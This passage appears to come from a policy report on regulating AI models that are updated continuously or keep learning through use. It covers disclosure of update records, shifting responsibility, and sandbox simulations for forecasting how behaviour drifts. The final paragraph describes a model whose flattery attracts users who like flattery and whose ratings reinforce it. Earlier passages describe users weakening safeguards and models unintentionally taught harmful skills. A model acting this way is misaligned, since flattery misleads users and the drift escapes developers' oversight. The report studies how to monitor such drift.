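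Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to object to mandatory triggers because of compliance costs, exposure to audits and lost flexibility. This is their inference about companies' interests, not reasons the companies gave. The cost objection is strongest for full safety evaluations, which can take far longer than the five hours a checkpoint may stay in service.

These reasons are much weaker for a bare record of dates and hashes. Software could log each deployment automatically, and the hash would reveal nothing useful about the weights. The record would reveal the pace of updates, but Cursor has published its five-hour cycle and continues to compete. Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it serves individual models, while the other six hosts in the scorecard study don't. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that the other hosts choose not to document it and that no technical barrier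 prevents them. They also note that aircraft, medicines and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes.

In all three states, a company that removes passages from its required reports must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the full text for five years. If a company removed a passage about its schedule of model updates, readers might still learn that the passage existed.

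### Rules and tests for models that keep learning

Wilf-Townsend argues that rules written for finished models will fit badly once models can change through use. A computing threshold becomes a poorer guide to a model's abilities if the model keeps gaining them after its developer has finished training it. A safety audit also becomes outdated. For example, a laboratory might certify that its model can't help make a biological weapon, and a pharmaceutical company might then unintentionally teach its own copy the missing skills.

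Responsibility also becomes less clear. In one of his examples, a developer prevents its model from discriminating by race, and a software company adapts the model for insurers. An insurance agent uses it for months and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but may not have been able to recognise it, while the developer had the expertise but no longer controlled the model. Rules for the company as a whole don't fully solve this problem, because they may mainly cover what the company does before release.

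The argument applies most strongly when a developer updates a separate model live for each customer. Under rolling release, the developer still chooses the data, tests each checkpoint and decides whether to deploy it, so responsibility is no harder to assign than for a yearly release, though the number of versions creates difficulty. The developer also keeps control of an internal model, but most of the public duties begin only when someone outside the company can use it.

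Wilf-Townsend sees three possible directions for regulation: continuous monitoring, examination of individual customers' models, and limits on how a developer lets its models change. Monitoring individual models could expose private conversations, because the models learn from them. Limits on learning avoid that problem but might prevent useful changes along with dangerous ones.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a different kind of safety test. They describe a system by its capabilities, meaning what it can do, and its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. Both can change as the system learns. If *z* is the system's present state, *x* the input, *y* its answer and *r* the reaction it receives, an update rule *U* produces the next state:

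*z*′ = *U*(*z*, *x*, *y*, *r*).

A conventional evaluation tests one value of *z*, but Pacchiardi and colleagues want to test where repeated use of the rule can lead. A developer would put the system in a sandbox and measure how its behaviour changed as it learned from many simulated users, including ordinary customers and people trying to weaken its safeguards. After release, monitoring software would forecast how the deployed system's behaviour would change, so that the developer could intervene before it became dangerous.

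Suppose a company runs its five-hour training loop in 300 separate simulations, each covering a year of updates. If none produces a model that gives dangerous help, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a year of updates would produce one is about 3/300, or 1%. A transparency report could then describe the training loop and the range of behaviour observed in the simulations. The company would have to publish a new report when it changed the loop or the model's behaviour left that range. It could apply the same method to an internal model that trains daily and include the results in its quarterly summaries to the state.

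The 1% figure would hold only if real users behaved like the simulated ones. Learning systems also influence their own future training. For example, a model that flatters people may attract users who like flattery, and their ratings then encourage more of it. Small differences between simulation and reality could grow with every update, and Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that forecasting may face fundamental limits, as it does in other dynamical systems. Side effects can also be hard to anticipate. In one case they cite, rewarding a "Nerdy" personality made a model more likely to mention goblins. The researchers recommend starting with today's systems, which already learn within a conversation or through stored notes, and using the results to design future systems whose development is easier to predict.
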